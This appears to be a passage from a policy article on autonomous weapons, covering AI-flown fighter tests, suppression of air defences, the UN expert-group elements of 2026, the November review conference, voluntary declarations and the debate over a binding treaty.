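The best-known European flights of a combat AI took place in Sweden between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in three tests of combat beyond visual range, with a pilot on board throughout. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. In the third test, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab and Helsing called the flights a success but haven't published the agent's reward function, a failure rate or how many times the pilot intervened.

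Those flights were all air-to-air. Germany's plans are closer to SEAD. It is converting 15 Eurofighters to an electronic-warfare version, the Eurofighter EK, which will carry anti-radiation missiles. Helsing is to supply software that analyses radar signals and helps choose the aircraft's self-protection measures. As Airbus describes it, the AI advises the crew on threats and doesn't select targets to destroy. Germany and Sweden are bound by Article 36, and Sweden has had a standing body for legal weapons reviews since 1974, but neither country appears to have published a review of Helsing's software.

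Chinese researchers publish a lot about learning agents in air combat. In 2023, a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre described a dogfight between two small real drones, in which an AI flying one beat a person flying the other from the ground. Such papers show what Chinese researchers can do with small aircraft and simulations, but they are poor evidence of what the Chinese air force has fielded. The air force's rules for testing and approving armed drones aren't public in comparable detail.

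In March 2026 China's defence ministry said that relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India. However, a position paper that China submitted to the UN talks in 2018 defined the weapons it wanted to ban very narrowly. They would be lethal, act without human control throughout their mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, an air-defence suppression drone with a working abort button would fall outside the ban, even if it chose its own targets.

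For Russia, even basic facts about testing and approval are hard to establish from public documents.

### What governments agreed in September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and members agreed in 2016 to set up the present expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025), which left open whether these would become law.

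The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished its talks on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, includes a summary by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, of the elements it discussed for a possible international agreement. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the law of war applies, require human judgement and control, and set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

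The UN description matters for SEAD because it classifies weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function were irrelevant. American policy, by contrast, gives some weight to how a weapon is meant to work. A drone that can choose and attack radars by itself might fall within the UN description even if its air force always switched that ability off.

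The chair distinguished, as the Pentagon's directive does, between a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses.

Testing was more contentious. The December 2025 draft said states should test these weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By September the chair was trying to make clear that this meant simulations and not testing on the battlefield, but he acknowledged that nobody had settled what makes a simulation realistic. Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which could be read as moving tests closer to the battlefield. Mexico wanted to keep the word "realistic", because limited software and biased algorithms need testing under conditions like those of actual use. In his summary of the adopted elements, the chair said only that people must be able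 to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

None of the drafts specified how many simulated missions an air force should run or how it should check that the simulator was accurate. This omission is reasonable in a text that covers every kind of weapon, but it would let a state satisfy the wording with an unrealistic simulator.

Governments reached consensus by removing stronger language. The chair dropped a paragraph against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Several countries regretted the removal. Chile also objected that the text no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the transcript of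 that afternoon's meeting.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's summary and Turkey's statement on the final day both use "control and human judgment", which seems to allow control by something other than a person, such as a monitoring program. Turkey added that it didn't read the phrase as requiring constant direct human control.

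The wording on legal reviews became firmer. The 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct them. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 36 already makes them an obligation. In its statement, Turkey counts the later paragraph among those that say "must". Turkey isn't a party to the protocol, however, and it joined the consensus on the understanding that each state would follow only its own existing duties. The change therefore creates no new duty for countries that aren't bound by Article 36.

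### The November review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next, and talked through the final night. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

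The expert group will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but ThePrint reported that in den Bosch told Reuters in March the deadline would realistically be missed.

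Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays an account in The Guardian. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates, though reluctant to accept a binding treaty, had looked for a compromise. The account lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law but also says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, so it leaves these countries' exact positions unclear.

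In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the Red Cross. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, though, and the countries most able to build these weapons can block a decision in Geneva. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

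### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made promises outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Sixty countries, including the United States and China, signed its closing statement, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. Israel attended but didn't sign, and Russia wasn't invited. Critics noted that the statement wasn't binding and didn't cover AI-guided drones.

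Later summits lost important signatories. China didn't endorse the "blueprint for action" from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is more specific about testing than most such texts. It calls on states to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should check that its critical safety features haven't deteriorated. The declaration also calls for legal reviews and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

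| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks for on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Parties to Additional Protocol I | No particular tests, but a reviewer needs evidence |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, until it changes the policy | Realistic tests, and suitable retesting after changes |
| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence | Testing throughout a system's life |
| UN elements of September 2026 | Nobody by themselves | Drafts called for testing that includes simulations |
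| Political Declaration | Nobody | Rigorous testing, and checks on systems that keep learning |

### Whether a treaty would help

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. This is possible, since a drone that reliably distinguished a missile radar from a weather radar might kill fewer civilians than a frightened pilot with seconds to decide. But Russia offered no test results to support the claim, and the other military powers publish too little for outsiders to check it.

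The American objections are narrower. US diplomats said that parts of the September draft misstated the law or duplicated existing prohibitions. For instance, they opposed a separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, because they thought other rules already covered such weapons. Loose wording could weaken the law if it suggested that an old rule applied only to the cases a new text mentioned.

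Supporters answer that general rules leave too much unsettled when a weapon picks its own target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. Pakistan argued that a commander can judge an attack lawful only by anticipating its effects, which requires a weapon that behaves predictably and consistently. It also argued that investigators can hold someone responsible afterwards only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

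A treaty like the one the Red Cross wants would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. It wouldn't necessarily ban SEAD drones. A drone that attacks radars targets equipment, even though people may be working beside it, so it would probably face limits on area, duration and the number of attacks. To show that the drone was predictable enough to avoid the ban, its air force would need much the same evidence that a legal reviewer would need.

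Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for approval. That may depend on a single software setting, which the owner can change quickly. Records of tests, approvals and refusals would be better evidence, if a government kept them and let others see them. On enforcement, the 2025 draft only required each state to have an internal system for investigating possible violations. In September, Russia asked to delete that requirement, calling it interference in domestic affairs.
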